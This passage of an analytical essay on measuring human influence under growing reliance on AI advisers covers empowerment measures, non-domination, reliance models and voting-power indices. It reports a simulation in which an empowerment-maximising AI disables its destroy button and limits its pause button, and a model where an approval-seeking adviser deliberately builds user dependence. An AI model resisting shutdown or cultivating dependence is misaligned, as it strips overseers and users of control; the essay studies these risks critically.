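Effective empowerment has the opposite problem with people whose behaviour never varies. A citizen who votes for the same party all her life scores zero for her vote, because an observer learns nothing from it. She may still have as much power to change the government as a neighbour who switches parties. Song and colleagues also say that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. This omits much of human influence, because people affect what happens mainly by persuading,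 paying or commanding one another.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a programming assistant to complete code while the next part was easy to predict, and to stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. In a trial with 18 people, participants preferred it to a comparison assistant 78% of the time, and they later deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. The trial didn't measure how much influence they had over the finished programs. Predictability is also a doubtful sign that a choice doesn't matter. A council member who has opposed every tax rise for ten years is easy to predict, but if software cast her vote, she would lose the chance to change her mind.

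Helping one person can reduce another's influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues simulated an assistant that learned to increase one user's empowerment while a bystander pursued goals nearby. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and training objective. A manager's scheduling software might similarly disempower colleagues by booking all the good meeting rooms. A survey of only people who use AI assistants could therefore find rising influence even if people as a whole were losing it.

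### Power that depends on an AI's help

Heitzig and Potham list several effects of their measure that people might not want. An AI that pursued it might gain more power for itself than it gave to people, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. It might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them cooperate. It might shift power from some people to others, or from one period to another. It might also give someone the means to harm themselves if it thought they probably wouldn't.

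The AI might also refuse to let people destroy it, or even pause it. In one simulation, the human had 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI generally disabled its "destroy" button, and it left the "pause" button working only if the chance that the human would use it at each opportunity was below about 1 in 11. The paper describes it as unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they happen only when they increase total human power as the formula measures it. But this assumes the formula is right. If most people would call an AI's refusal to be switched off a loss of human power, that is evidence against the formula.

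The refusal follows from counting the AI's help as part of people's power. With a faithful adviser, the council's members always get what they want, so they have 1 bit of power at ε = 1, just as they do at ε = 0. In Heitzig and Potham's model the AI never knows people's goals, so the adviser would have to learn them from something the members did, such as filling in a questionnaire. Yang and colleagues point out that people may be able to reach a state only because someone else does the work, so they look at the effect of a person's own actions. For the council, one could hold the recommendation fixed and change only the members' own judgment, which would never change the outcome at ε = 1.

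As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest assuming a small chance at every step that the AI will break down or turn against human power. If the faithful adviser has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming indifferent before the next vote, the members' power falls to 0.98 bits at ε = 0.2 and to 0.85 bits at ε = 1, so the measure now distinguishes the two councils. If the chance is 1 in 100, the council at ε = 1 still scores 0.99 bits.

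The remedy is only as accurate as the estimate of that chance, and there may be no record of past failures to base it on. The average also mixes two very different situations. In 99 cases out of 100, the members at ε = 1 get everything they want, and in the other case their wishes have no effect. Finding out how badly off they could be requires calculating what they could still achieve after the adviser fails.

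## Measuring what people can secure against opposition

With a faithful adviser at ε = 1, the council's members get what most of them want, but only because the adviser keeps recommending it. A fourth family of measures counts only what people could secure by their own choices even if the adviser, or whoever controls it, opposed them.

### The kindly master

The idea comes from the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and defines freedom as non-domination. This means that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will, whether or not they use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes slaves whose master may whip them whenever he likes but is good-natured and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom only meant that nobody interferes with you, these slaves would be fairly free, and one who learned to read his master's moods and stay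 out of trouble would become freer still. Republicans find this absurd, because the slave still does everything by permission.

Philip Pettit, the best-known modern republican philosopher, counts four kinds of interference in *Domination and Subordination* (2026): removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. In his example, a worker whose employer could fire her for speaking out about politics, but lets her say what she likes at election time, has latitude but not freedom. She might not know about the employer's power until later, so a survey that asked people whether they felt in control could miss domination completely.

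In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies the argument to a superintelligent AI that cares about people. He compares those people to pets with kind owners. Even if the AI never wanted to harm them, they would be unfree as long as it could do so, because they could not stop it. Sparrow thinks they could be free only if the AI were unable to act against them, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

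The council's faithful adviser is like the kindly master in some ways, but it can't punish members who ignore it. Its power comes from their habit of doing what it recommends. Pettit also says a dominating agent must know about its power, and software may not. Neither point matters for measuring what people can secure. The members would lose the vote whether the bad recommendations came from a fault in the software or the supplier had planned them.

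### Who counts as an opponent

A common objection to the republican view is that it makes freedom impossible, because almost anyone could interfere with anyone else. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could control him together, but who are all too kind to do so. Simpson argues that if one master's kindness can't make a slave free, the kindness of three can't either. But everyone who lives among other people is in much the same position, so by this standard even kings and generals are not free. In a village, for example, the other villagers could always gang up on one person, and often only their own decency prevents it.

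Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that people who might form a gang don't yet have a gang's power. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park near her home every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her, but only if both wanted to, each knew that the other did, and both knew of a plan, such as where to meet. In a healthy society, it is risky even to ask a neighbour to join in. By contrast, the white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century all knew that if one of them told a black customer to leave, the others would help force him out. They had power over him even when they let him stay.

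This seems a good answer about strangers in a park, but it isn't very reassuring about AI, because a single system that advises all three members of a council, or three million people, doesn't have to find accomplices.

The dispute also shows that a measure has to specify who the opponent is. Even at ε = 0, any two members of the council can outvote the third, so no member can secure anything if her colleagues count as opponents. The three together can secure whatever they agree on. The calculations below treat the humans as one side and the adviser as the other.

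Republican theorists do consider probability, although critics often think they don't. Lovett and Pettit set aside how likely a powerful person is to turn hostile, but they want that person to be as likely as possible to fail if it happens. A researcher could try to calculate this second probability.

### A model of reliance that grows

Oberman does this for a person who takes advice from an AI system, and cites Pettit's idea of non-domination as the one he is making quantitative. His model has two equations. The first describes how events move from one round to the next:

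xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(· | xₜ) + εₜ D(· | xₜ, mₜ)

Here xₜ is the state of the person's task in round t, such as where she is on a drive, and mₜ is the adviser's message. The sign ~ means that the next state is drawn at random from the probabilities on the right. T₀ gives those probabilities if she does what she would have done unaided, and D gives them if she does what the message directs. The second equation describes her reliance:

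εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ)

In each round, a fraction δ of her reliance fades, and the message adds a fraction η of the gap between her current reliance and 1. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. If δ and η are both 0.1 in every round, reliance settles at η/(η + δ) = 0.5. If δ is 0 instead, reliance approaches 1. Oberman deliberately left the quality of the advice out of the equation because he wanted results that hold however good or bad the advice is.

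He then defines a person's power by what she can guarantee:

W(x, ε) = max over her plans, min over the adviser's messages, of V(x, ε)

V is the value of what happens to her over time, according to a utility function u that measures how good each outcome is for her. She picks the plan that does best when the adviser sends the messages that are worst for that plan. The calculation holds ε fixed. Her power is the collection of these values, one for every u that a person could have.

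A small amount of reliance can greatly lower the guarantee over a long period, because one mistake affects every later round. Oberman proves that the guarantee can fall by at most ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and each round is worth at most 1. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 5, which is half of the maximum possible total of 10.

### Four conditions on a measure of power

Oberman sets four conditions for measuring power in this setting:

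1. The measure must not need a prior, which is an assumption about how likely a person is to have each possible goal.
2. It must measure steering, not luck.
3. It must have a meaningful zero and maximum. An adviser whose messages have no effect has zero power, and one whom people always obey has as much as if it acted directly.
4. It must be usable as a loss, so that subtraction shows how much less a person attains than she could have at the start.

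He argues that POWER, which averages how well an agent could do over many possible reward functions, fails the first two conditions. Its result depends on which rewards the researcher assumes are likely, and an agent scores highly in a place where good things happen whatever it does. Channel capacity fails only the fourth condition, because no one could say whether a person who lost two bits of it had lost anything she cared about.

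Oberman needs two measures of his own to meet all four conditions. The first, the adviser's power, is how far its messages could move events from the course they would have taken without it, and it meets the third condition. The second, the person's guaranteed value, meets the fourth, but only after he chooses the utility function she started with. A researcher therefore has to find out what she wants, which channel capacity doesn't require.

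Using only one utility function can also make luck look like control. A farmer who wants rain and lives where it rains every day can count on getting it, even though she has no control over the weather. The researcher can detect this only by also calculating what she could secure if she wanted a dry week.

### Comparing power without a single score

Some comparisons of power don't require choosing a utility function. A person has at least as much power in situation A as in situation B if she could bring about in A every future that she could bring about in B. Equivalently, whatever she wanted, she could do at least as well in A as in B. This ranking is called a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked. For example, it doesn't rank a rich person who can't leave the house against a poor person who can travel, because each has possibilities that the other lacks.

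A measure is monotone if it never contradicts this partial order. Oberman treats POWER and channel capacity as examples. Monotone measures can rank the rich person and the poor one differently, but they have to agree on any pair that the partial order ranks.

His main result about human power is that higher reliance never raises any monotone measure of it. Suppose a person's reliance on the adviser rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The adviser could send the most harmful messages 40% of the time, and otherwise recommend whatever she was about to do anyway. She would then act on a harmful message with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as before. The adviser can therefore do at least as much harm at 0.5 as at 0.2, and possibly more.

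The proof needs what Oberman calls the echo assumption, which is that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, with the same results as if she had thought of it herself. This is realistic for a language model, which can produce almost any text, but less so for an adviser whose recommendations someone else checks. If a pharmacist refuses to fill dangerous prescriptions, a patient who follows her doctor's advice may be safer, even in the worst case, than one who treats herself, so relying more on the doctor could increase the patient's power.

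The result also covers only people who either obey a message or ignore it. For someone who learns from the advice and makes her own plan, power at ε = 0 and ε = 1 is the same as in the simpler case, but Oberman leaves open whether power falls steadily between those values.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

Because reliance grows, a test on the first day can't show how much power a person will have later. In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task she values at 1 and an easy one she values at 0. Alone, she would always do the hard one. The adviser's ordinary messages push her towards the easy one, so she can guarantee a value of 1 − ε per round.

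The adviser maximises her approval. An ordinary answer earns 1. A message designed to build reliance earns 0.9 but closes 1% of the gap between ε and its maximum. The adviser also earns ε in every round, because people who already rely on an adviser question it less and rate it higher. Reliance does not fade, and γ is 0.95.

Building reliance in the first round lowers approval by 0.1 in that round and raises it by 0.01 in each later round, before discounting. The discounted gains add up to 0.097 over a session of 15 rounds, which is less than the initial loss, and to 0.102 over 16 rounds, which is more. If reliance returns to zero after every 15 rounds, the adviser's best strategy is therefore never to build it. Without resets, Oberman's formulas imply that the adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until ε reached about 0.47. With γ = 0.99, it would continue until ε was about 0.9.

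Oberman chose these numbers for illustration, so 15 rounds has no special significance for a real assistant. But the example shows that the same software could leave one group of users independent and make another dependent only because the second group had longer conversations. Researchers would have to measure ε repeatedly, in sessions as long as people's actual conversations.

### The council against its adviser

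Suppose all three council members want a yes vote. The worst recommendation the adviser can give them is no, and yes then wins only if at least two of them ignore the adviser's recommendation. This happens with probability q(ε), the same formula that gave their responsiveness with an indifferent adviser.

| Reliance ε | Chance of a yes that the members can guarantee | Actual chance, indifferent adviser | Actual chance, faithful adviser |
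|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.896 | 0.948 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.028 | 0.514 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The guarantee is the same whichever adviser the council has. With a faithful adviser at ε = 1, the members have full responsiveness but can't guarantee anything. The two measures are compatible because responsiveness describes what happens if the members change and the adviser stays as it is, while the guarantee describes what happens if the adviser changes. Heitzig and Potham's remedy required an estimate of how likely the adviser is to fail, but calculating the guarantee doesn't.

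Oberman considers a similar adviser, which always recommends what the person would have done anyway, and writes that "kindness does not restore the guarantee". But his overall index of disempowerment shows no loss in this case. The index is the guarantee people have lost, plus any harm from where events have already taken them, minus a credit for the help they actually get. For the council at ε = 1 with a faithful adviser, the lost guarantee and the credit are both 1, so the index is 0. With an indifferent adviser at ε = 0.5, the lost guarantee is 0.5 and the credit is 0.25, so the index is 0.25. It would be better to publish the lost guarantee and the credit separately, because the index is the same for a council that depends completely on a faithful adviser as for one that has never used an adviser.

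### Doctors, pilots and officials

Measuring the worst case can make ordinary dependence look alarming. A doctor could poison her patients, a pilot could crash the plane, and an official could lose someone's pension. If every such possibility counted as lost influence, the score would probably fall as a society trained more specialists, even though most people would say medicine has given them more control over their lives.

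Part of the answer is that Oberman measures the loss against what a person could have secured alone. A patient who would certainly die without treatment loses no guarantee of survival by obeying her doctor, whereas a passenger who could have stayed safely at home loses one by boarding a plane.

Republican theorists add that power doesn't dominate people if they control it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Pettit's example of Andrea, who hands Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with 24 hours' notice. Bob may refuse her pleas that evening, but he does so on her terms. Similarly, Congress can give the Federal Reserve discretion over policy without making citizens less free, as long as the bank has to answer for how it uses that discretion. Other checks on power include patients' complaints to a licensing board and citizens' lawsuits against officials.

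A researcher could include such checks in the calculation. Suppose an independent auditor catches nine out of ten hostile recommendations before the council sees them, and the members then vote on their own judgment. At ε = 1, the probability of a yes that the members can guarantee rises from 0 to 0.9, although they rely on the adviser just as much. The new figure is only as accurate as the estimate of how often the auditor would succeed, and auditors may come to depend on AI too. Oberman raises the same worry about any institution that tries to limit AI influence, because the people who run it use AI themselves.

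It is also unclear how high the guarantee should be. Pettit thinks protection can be incomplete as long as people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This eyeball test is a sensible standard for employers and workers, but a researcher can't use it to decide whether a guarantee of 0.9 is enough.

Even a real loss may be worth accepting. Children depend heavily on their parents, and few people would abolish families to make children more independent. But laws that gave children rights reduced parents' arbitrary power and left children better off, so measuring dependence can be useful even when few people want to end it.

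### What people would do unaided

The other main objection concerns T₀, what people would do without the adviser. Researchers could observe this when the adviser first arrives. After that, people's skills fade from lack of practice, but Oberman's index still compares people with what they could do at the start. He accepts this limitation, but replies that fading skills are a further loss, which strengthens his warnings, and that breaking the habit of following advice would not bring the skills back.

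The further loss can be large. The table assumes that council members always vote for what they want when they use their own judgment. Suppose instead that they are out of practice with budgets, so that each independently picks the wrong option a quarter of the time when using their own judgment. At ε = 0.2, a member facing a hostile adviser then votes the right way with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the council gets the result its members want with probability 0.648. A researcher who measured reliance but not skill would overestimate that probability as 0.896.

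The size of the members' loss also depends on the baseline. It is 0.196 relative to what they can do unaided today, because they would now get the result they want with probability only 0.844 even at ε = 0. Relative to what they could do before they had an adviser, it is 0.352. The older baseline seems right for measuring how much influence people have lost, and today's for deciding whether they would be better off without the adviser now. A researcher who wants both measures has to test people before they start using an adviser, then test them again without it every few years.

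## The case that there is no single quantity to measure

When a council relies completely on a faithful adviser, its members' responsiveness is 1 and their guarantee is 0. Anyone who wants a single number for the council's influence has to justify using one or the other. Some sceptics think nobody can justify that choice, and reject any index that ranks every society on one scale. Others make the stronger claim that nobody can measure influence at all.

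### No common unit

Dahl could not say whether he had more power over his students than the police had over parked cars. He also imagines that he can get his son to take a bath and brush his teeth every evening, while his neighbour can get his own son to bring him breakfast in bed. Dahl controls two actions and the neighbour only one, but that hardly shows that Dahl has more power. Nor is persuading 49 students to support a bill equivalent to persuading 49 senators. Dahl concluded that the meaning of "power" doesn't settle which cases are comparable, so researchers must decide based on what they want to find out.

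Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared five formal definitions of power and found at least four different meanings. By one definition, power is control over what happens, and by another it is control over someone else's rewards. One can increase while the other decreases. A man who gains the ability to punish all his colleagues may drive them to unite against him, and so have less control over what happens.

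Riker also imagines three people who have equal chances of affecting an outcome but can't affect one another, like the council's members at ε = 0. The Shapley-Shubik index gives each of them a third of the power. Its scores always add up to 1, so power can move between people but the total never changes. Under Dahl's formula, the total here is zero, because nobody has any power over anyone else.

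*Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read, 2011) revisits the question of whether one person's gain in power must be another's loss. If it must, people can lose power only to someone or something else, so measuring the human share would be enough. Otherwise, people and AI systems could both lose power, perhaps by repeatedly blocking each other's plans.

Riker's "initial emotion" was that political scientists should banish the concept of power, but in the end he only asked them to state what kind of cause they meant. James March, who had devised one of the five definitions, called power "a disappointing concept" that gives "surprisingly little purchase" on complex systems. The passage, from his essay *The Power of Power* (1966), appears in *The Domain of Politics*.

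March's reasoning is a problem for more than a single index. Suppose a researcher scores two groups' power and predicts that the stronger one will win. If the weaker one wins, the researcher can say that the stronger group didn't use its power. Unless the researcher can also predict when groups use their power, no result could prove the scores wrong, and we would learn nothing from them.

This is a serious objection to counts of resources, but experiments can avoid it. An estimate of ε from practice questions predicts how many votes will change the next time the adviser changes its recommendation, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

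### Profiles instead of totals

The lack of a common unit matters less if researchers score each subject separately. Dahl and his colleagues ranked their 34 senators once on foreign policy and once on taxes and economic policy. Harry Byrd came near the top on taxes and near the bottom on foreign policy, while Theodore Green's rankings were the reverse. Some senators may have ranked high only because they took the side they expected to win, but averaging the two rankings would still have put both men near the middle and hidden the difference between them.

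Here is a similar profile for the council. It shows the members' responsiveness when they have an indifferent adviser and rely on that adviser more for some subjects than for others.

| Year | Budgets | Hiring | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.972 | 0.972 |

However much weight budgets are given, the members lost influence between the first year and the second, then regained some by the third. But they had more influence in the third year than in the first only if budgets carry less than about 16% of the weight, and otherwise had less. A partial order, like the one Oberman uses for a person's power, leaves the first and third years unranked.

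A profile with many subjects, however, may rarely give a clear ranking. If three subjects moved up or down independently with equal probability, all three would move the same way one year in four. With 20 subjects, this would happen about once in 500,000 years. A clear ranking is more likely if growing reliance on AI lowers people's influence over many subjects together, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Without a common unit, researchers therefore can't construct a single index, but they can still detect a general decline.

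### No collective will

Another objection is that there may be no collective will for outcomes to follow. In the council's choice between a park, a library and a pool, for example, each member's ranking was consistent, but the majority's was circular. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), William Riker used results from social choice theory to argue that elections can't reveal what the people want. If every option would lose a majority vote to some other option, the result depends on who sets the agenda or who votes insincerely. He thought elections could at most let voters remove officials they disliked.

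Riker also pointed out that different voting methods can produce different winners from the same preferences. Suppose nine residents rank the three options like this:

| Number of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Park | Library | Pool |
| 3 | Pool | Library | Park |
| 2 | Library | Pool | Park |

Suppose nine residents of a town rank a park, a pool and a library. The park gets the most first choices. In a runoff between the two options with the most first choices, the pool beats the park 5–4. The library would beat either of them in a direct vote, 5–4 against the park and 6–3 against the pool. A researcher who wanted to know whether the town had followed its residents' wishes would first have to choose a voting method.

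How much this matters depends partly on how common cycles are. If each of three voters is equally likely to rank three options in any of the six possible orders, there are 216 combinations, and 12 of them (5.6%) produce a cycle. The figure rises to about 9% with a very large number of voters, and higher still with more options.

Gerry Mackie argues in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that real cycles are much rarer, because people's preferences aren't random. He re-examined Riker's historical cases, including American disputes about slavery before the Civil War, and rejected Riker's claims that they involved cycles. People often judge options along a single scale, such as cost, which makes cycles less likely. If nobody ranks the middle of three options last, no cycle is possible. None of the nine residents ranks the library last, so there is no cycle, although the voting methods still disagree.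 Mackie thinks reasonable methods usually agree in practice, but a careful researcher would check by trying several.

The objection most weakens measures of congruence, which compare outcomes with what the majority wants. Even these measures work for a single yes-or-no question, where majority preferences can't form a cycle. For other questions, researchers could report how often there was no clear majority favourite and calculate congruence for the remaining questions. Measuring responsiveness and guarantees doesn't require a collective will, since researchers can ask what would happen if a group came to agree.

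### Whether people ever steered

People may never have had much say in where their civilization was going. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, gives reasons to think so in *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, a February 2025 interview. Societies that adopt a powerful technology tend to outcompete those that don't, even if nobody is forced to use it. Japan, for example, deliberately limited its technological development for centuries. In 1853, American steam warships sailed into Tokyo Bay, and the United States then forced the country to open to trade. Within 15 years, Japan was transforming itself to catch up.

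Dafoe calls this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. It can spread a technology that makes most people worse off. He mentions evidence that the median person's health and welfare probably declined after people took up farming, and stayed lower for much of the time before the Industrial Revolution.

Under competition, people can also have influence over their own country without having similar influence over the world. Suppose the citizens of ten countries vote on whether their own country should build a new weapon. Eight countries vote for it, then conquer the two that voted against it. All ten governments do what their citizens wanted, but the weapon ends up everywhere, as it would if only one country had built it and conquered the rest. People could have prevented this only if all ten countries had refused, which would have required humanity to act almost as a single agent.

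Effects can also fade. Dafoe says that when people push a social system in one direction, it may push back just as hard. His examples of persistent trends include the economies of Germany and Japan, which returned to their prewar paths less than a decade after the devastation of the Second World War. A researcher who measured a reform's effect after two years might therefore find much more influence than one who waited twenty.

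The economist Robin Hanson has a similar worry about culture. In his essays on "cultural drift", he argues that there used to be many small societies with different customs, and that famine, disease and war tended to eliminate those whose customs harmed them. Now there are a few large cultures that change quickly and rarely die out, so harmful changes can accumulate. One of his main examples is falling birth rates, which result from many individual decisions, hardly any of them made in order to shrink the population. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will weaken the process that removes damaging beliefs, whereas Hanson thinks it is already weak.

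Determinism is more convincing about broad trends than about details. Dafoe himself thinks people have some ability to steer how technologies develop, who develops them and what they are first used for. An essay from the Cosmos Institute quotes a much stronger claim, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now. The essay calls this "technocalvinism", after the Calvinist belief that God decides before people are born who will be saved. *No True Scotland* describes premodern societies whose technologies developed in surprisingly different ways, and argues that more paths were viable than people tend to assume. Such cases are weaker evidence about the present, because modern states compete with rivals worldwide.

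Even if strong determinism were true, researchers could still measure influence, and they would find almost none. The harder problem is that humanity has only one history, so nobody can find out what would have happened if everyone had made different choices about farming or steam power. This seems to rule out measuring humanity's influence over its whole course, but not its influence over smaller matters that researchers can compare between places. For example, the less educated Brazilians whose votes would have been lost without the new voting machines clearly had some influence over health spending.

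### The missing baseline

If people had little influence to begin with, a low score today would not show that AI had reduced it. *Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the claim that societal systems are already fairly well aligned with what people want. It clarifies in a footnote that this doesn't mean the systems are just or satisfy people completely. Without a measurement of that alignment, nobody can say how much people have to lose.

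The starting level might also have been falling before AI had much effect on it. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of American adults at or below the lowest numbered level of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. People who struggle to read are probably less able to follow what their government is doing or to check advice from an official or a chatbot. A researcher who began measuring in 2025 could easily blame AI for a decline that was already under way.

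One remedy is to track changes in influence instead of its level. Suppose a measure is always 0.2 too high. If people's true influence falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the measured score falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The researcher gets the size of the fall right without knowing the true level. A fall of 0.2 also shows that people had at least 0.2 to lose, which would refute the claim that they had never had any influence. But the researcher would report that people had lost 29% of their influence, when they had lost 40%.

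This works only if the error stays the same, and AI might change it. For example, if people started asking chatbots to fill in surveys for them, the answers might become a worse guide to what those people want. A researcher could also measure a decline correctly but attribute it to AI when an older trend caused it. Measuring for several years before an institution adopts AI would help, as would comparing it with similar institutions that adopt AI later.

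### Choosing a measure and choosing an ideal

Some disagreements about influence would remain even if researchers had perfect data. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that certain concepts, such as art and democracy, are essentially contested. People agree that such things are valuable but disagree about what matters most in them, and they can argue reasonably without ever agreeing. Lukes later applied the idea to power. *Power and Luck*, which he wrote with LaDawn Haglund, describes the debates about how to study power as endless.

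At ε = 1 with a faithful adviser, three observers might agree about everything that happens on the council and still disagree about its members' influence. One believes in fair procedures and says the members have as much influence as ever, because each still has an equal vote. Another thinks government should carry out people's wishes and also sees no loss of influence, because a change in those wishes would change the outcome. A republican says the members have lost their influence because they could not resist a hostile adviser. Choosing an official measure would mean siding with one of these political ideals.

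The sceptic in Dahl's imaginary dialogue suggests labelling the different measures Power 1, Power 2 and so on. This would stop people from mistaking one measure for another, but researchers would lose the general concept, which the theorist in the dialogue wants to keep as a standard for criticising the measures.

Disagreement about a concept doesn't prevent measurement. People disagree about what poverty is, for instance, but statisticians can still count the people who can't afford enough food and, separately, the people who earn far less than the typical income. Readers can then decide which figure matters more to them.

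The republican and the observer who cares about people's wishes will sometimes agree. If the council has an indifferent adviser and reliance rises from 0.2 to 0.9, its members' responsiveness, guarantee and capability to reach either goal all fall, so both can say that the members have lost influence. With a faithful adviser, the same rise in reliance would lower the guarantee but leave responsiveness at 1, and a government that depended on such an adviser would be tempted to publish only the responsiveness score.

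## How to divide causation between humans and AI

A museum's director tells an AI system to draft a plan that saves £50,000 a year. The system proposes closing on Mondays, and the museum does so after the finance officer approves the plan. Measuring human influence over things that people and AI systems do together requires a way to decide how much of the closure to attribute to the director, the finance officer and the system. This case is harder than the council's, where the adviser can only recommend yes or no on an existing question.

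People who disagree about the museum may be answering different questions. One person might ask what would have happened without each contributor. There would have been no plan without the director, and it would have stayed a draft without the officer's approval. Without the AI system, the director would probably have asked a colleague, who might have suggested raising ticket prices. Another person might ask what share each contributed, which requires a rule for splitting the result. A third might care most about who set the aim. The director wanted to save money, but nobody at the museum had set out to close it on Mondays.

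### The but-for test

Courts often decide whether one thing caused another by asking whether the second would have happened without the first. By this test, the director, the AI system and the finance officer were each a full cause of the Monday closing, and the test can't be used to divide the result among them.

The test also fails under overdetermination. If the director had asked two AI systems and both had proposed closing on Mondays, taking away either one would have changed nothing, so neither would count as a cause. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but her throw fails the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

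AI systems may often duplicate one another in this way, because their developers train them on much the same text. If every system on the market would have proposed Monday closing, the director's choice of system didn't affect the outcome. But if no colleague would have thought of Monday closing, the outcome may still have depended on AI systems as a class. To measure collective human influence, it therefore makes sense to imagine changing all the AI systems at once.

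Imagining all the humans removed at once is less informative. Without people there would be no museum and no AI systems, so people are a but-for cause of everything AI systems do, however little say they have. A better question is what would have happened if people had wanted something else.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern handle overdetermination by counting the changes in circumstances needed to make a contributor decisive. If the smallest number needed is k, the contributor's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k). A voter in an 11–0 election becomes decisive once five others switch sides, so her degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each voter in the majority has a degree of 1. In a 3–0 vote on the council, each member's degree is 1/2, compared with 2/3 on Abizadeh and Vetta's recursive measure.

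The two AI systems that both proposed Monday closing would also get 1/2 each. These numbers aren't shares of a whole, however, since the six voters on the winning side of the 6–5 election get 1 each, for a total of 6.

The results depend on how the researcher describes the case, even one as simple as two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Billy gets 0 because his rock never hit anything. Suzy gets 1 if the description allows for the possibility that Billy throws and misses, because her throw is then decisive without any change to what happened to his rock. She gets 1/2 if the description assumes that Billy never misses, because her throw is then decisive only if we imagine that he doesn't throw.

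Some evidence suggests that people assign responsibility in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research on how people explain events, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. A version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted people's judgments of responsibility better than either the but-for test or a rule based only on how far each player's count was from the right answer. This supports the measure as a description of how people judge responsibility, but those judgments could still be a poor guide to who influenced what.

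Someone who approves an AI's work may also not know what it will do. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what she knew when she acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and none of them knows which one has the only live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

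Similarly, the finance officer could be fully responsible for the closing but bear little blame for the cancellation of a school's Monday visits if she had no reason to expect it. Chockler and Halpern also calculate blame from what a person ought to have known, so she could bear more blame if she should have checked the bookings. They deliberately leave out intentions, so neither number can be used to identify who set the aim.

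### Splitting the credit

The Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides credit into shares. Each contributor's share is what they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. The Shapley-Shubik index applies the same method to voting.

For example, a clerk can process 40 applications a day alone and 100 with an AI system, which can't do anything until she starts it. If the clerk joins first, she adds 40 and the system adds 60. If the system joins first, it adds nothing and she adds 100. Across the two orders, she adds an average of 70 and the system adds an average of 30, so she gets 70% of the credit.

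Suppose that a new version of the system could process 90 applications unattended. The office still has the clerk start it, and together they still process 100. The system would now add 90 if it joined first, leaving her 10, so her share would fall to 25%, even though only the system's ability to work without her has changed. If office rules forbid running it unattended and the calculation respects those rules, her share stays at 70%. Choosing between these figures is another form of the choice between formal and effective influence.

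There may also be no true way to divide the credit. A field's area depends on its length and width, but nobody can say what percentage is due to the length. The Shapley value is a fair rule for sharing a bonus, which has to go to somebody, but influence doesn't have to be shared out. A researcher who reports percentages should therefore explain why they are needed.

### Voters who follow other voters

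The Penrose-Banzhaf measure treats votes as independent, but advice makes them depend on one another. Bovens and Beisbart's *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters* (2008) discusses five voters who always vote the same way. If four of them copy the fifth, she decides every result, even though changing any one vote alone would never change the result.

Their measure compares the chance that a proposal passes as things are with the chance that it would pass if one voter had voted the other way. It includes her effect on anyone who follows her, and averages the difference over how often she votes yes and no. Their example uses the names of three US Supreme Court justices. Each is equally likely to vote yes or no, and Ginsburg votes independently. Thomas votes the same way as Scalia nine times in ten, either because he follows Scalia or because they think alike.

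| Judge | Influence if Thomas follows Scalia | Influence if they think alike |
|---|---|---|
| Scalia | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Thomas | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ginsburg | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first case, a proposal that Scalia opposes passes only if both other justices support it, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If he switched to yes, Thomas would probably switch too, and the chance of passing would rise to 0.95. In the second case, his switch would not change Thomas's vote. The two courts would have identical voting records, so no amount of data from the minutes could show whether Scalia's influence was 0.9 or 0.5.

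In *How to make a difference*, Beisbart and Bovens (2009) rule out backtracking, so a switch by Thomas never changes Scalia's vote, even when Thomas follows Scalia. Ingham and Kolodny do the same for the man who prays for rain.

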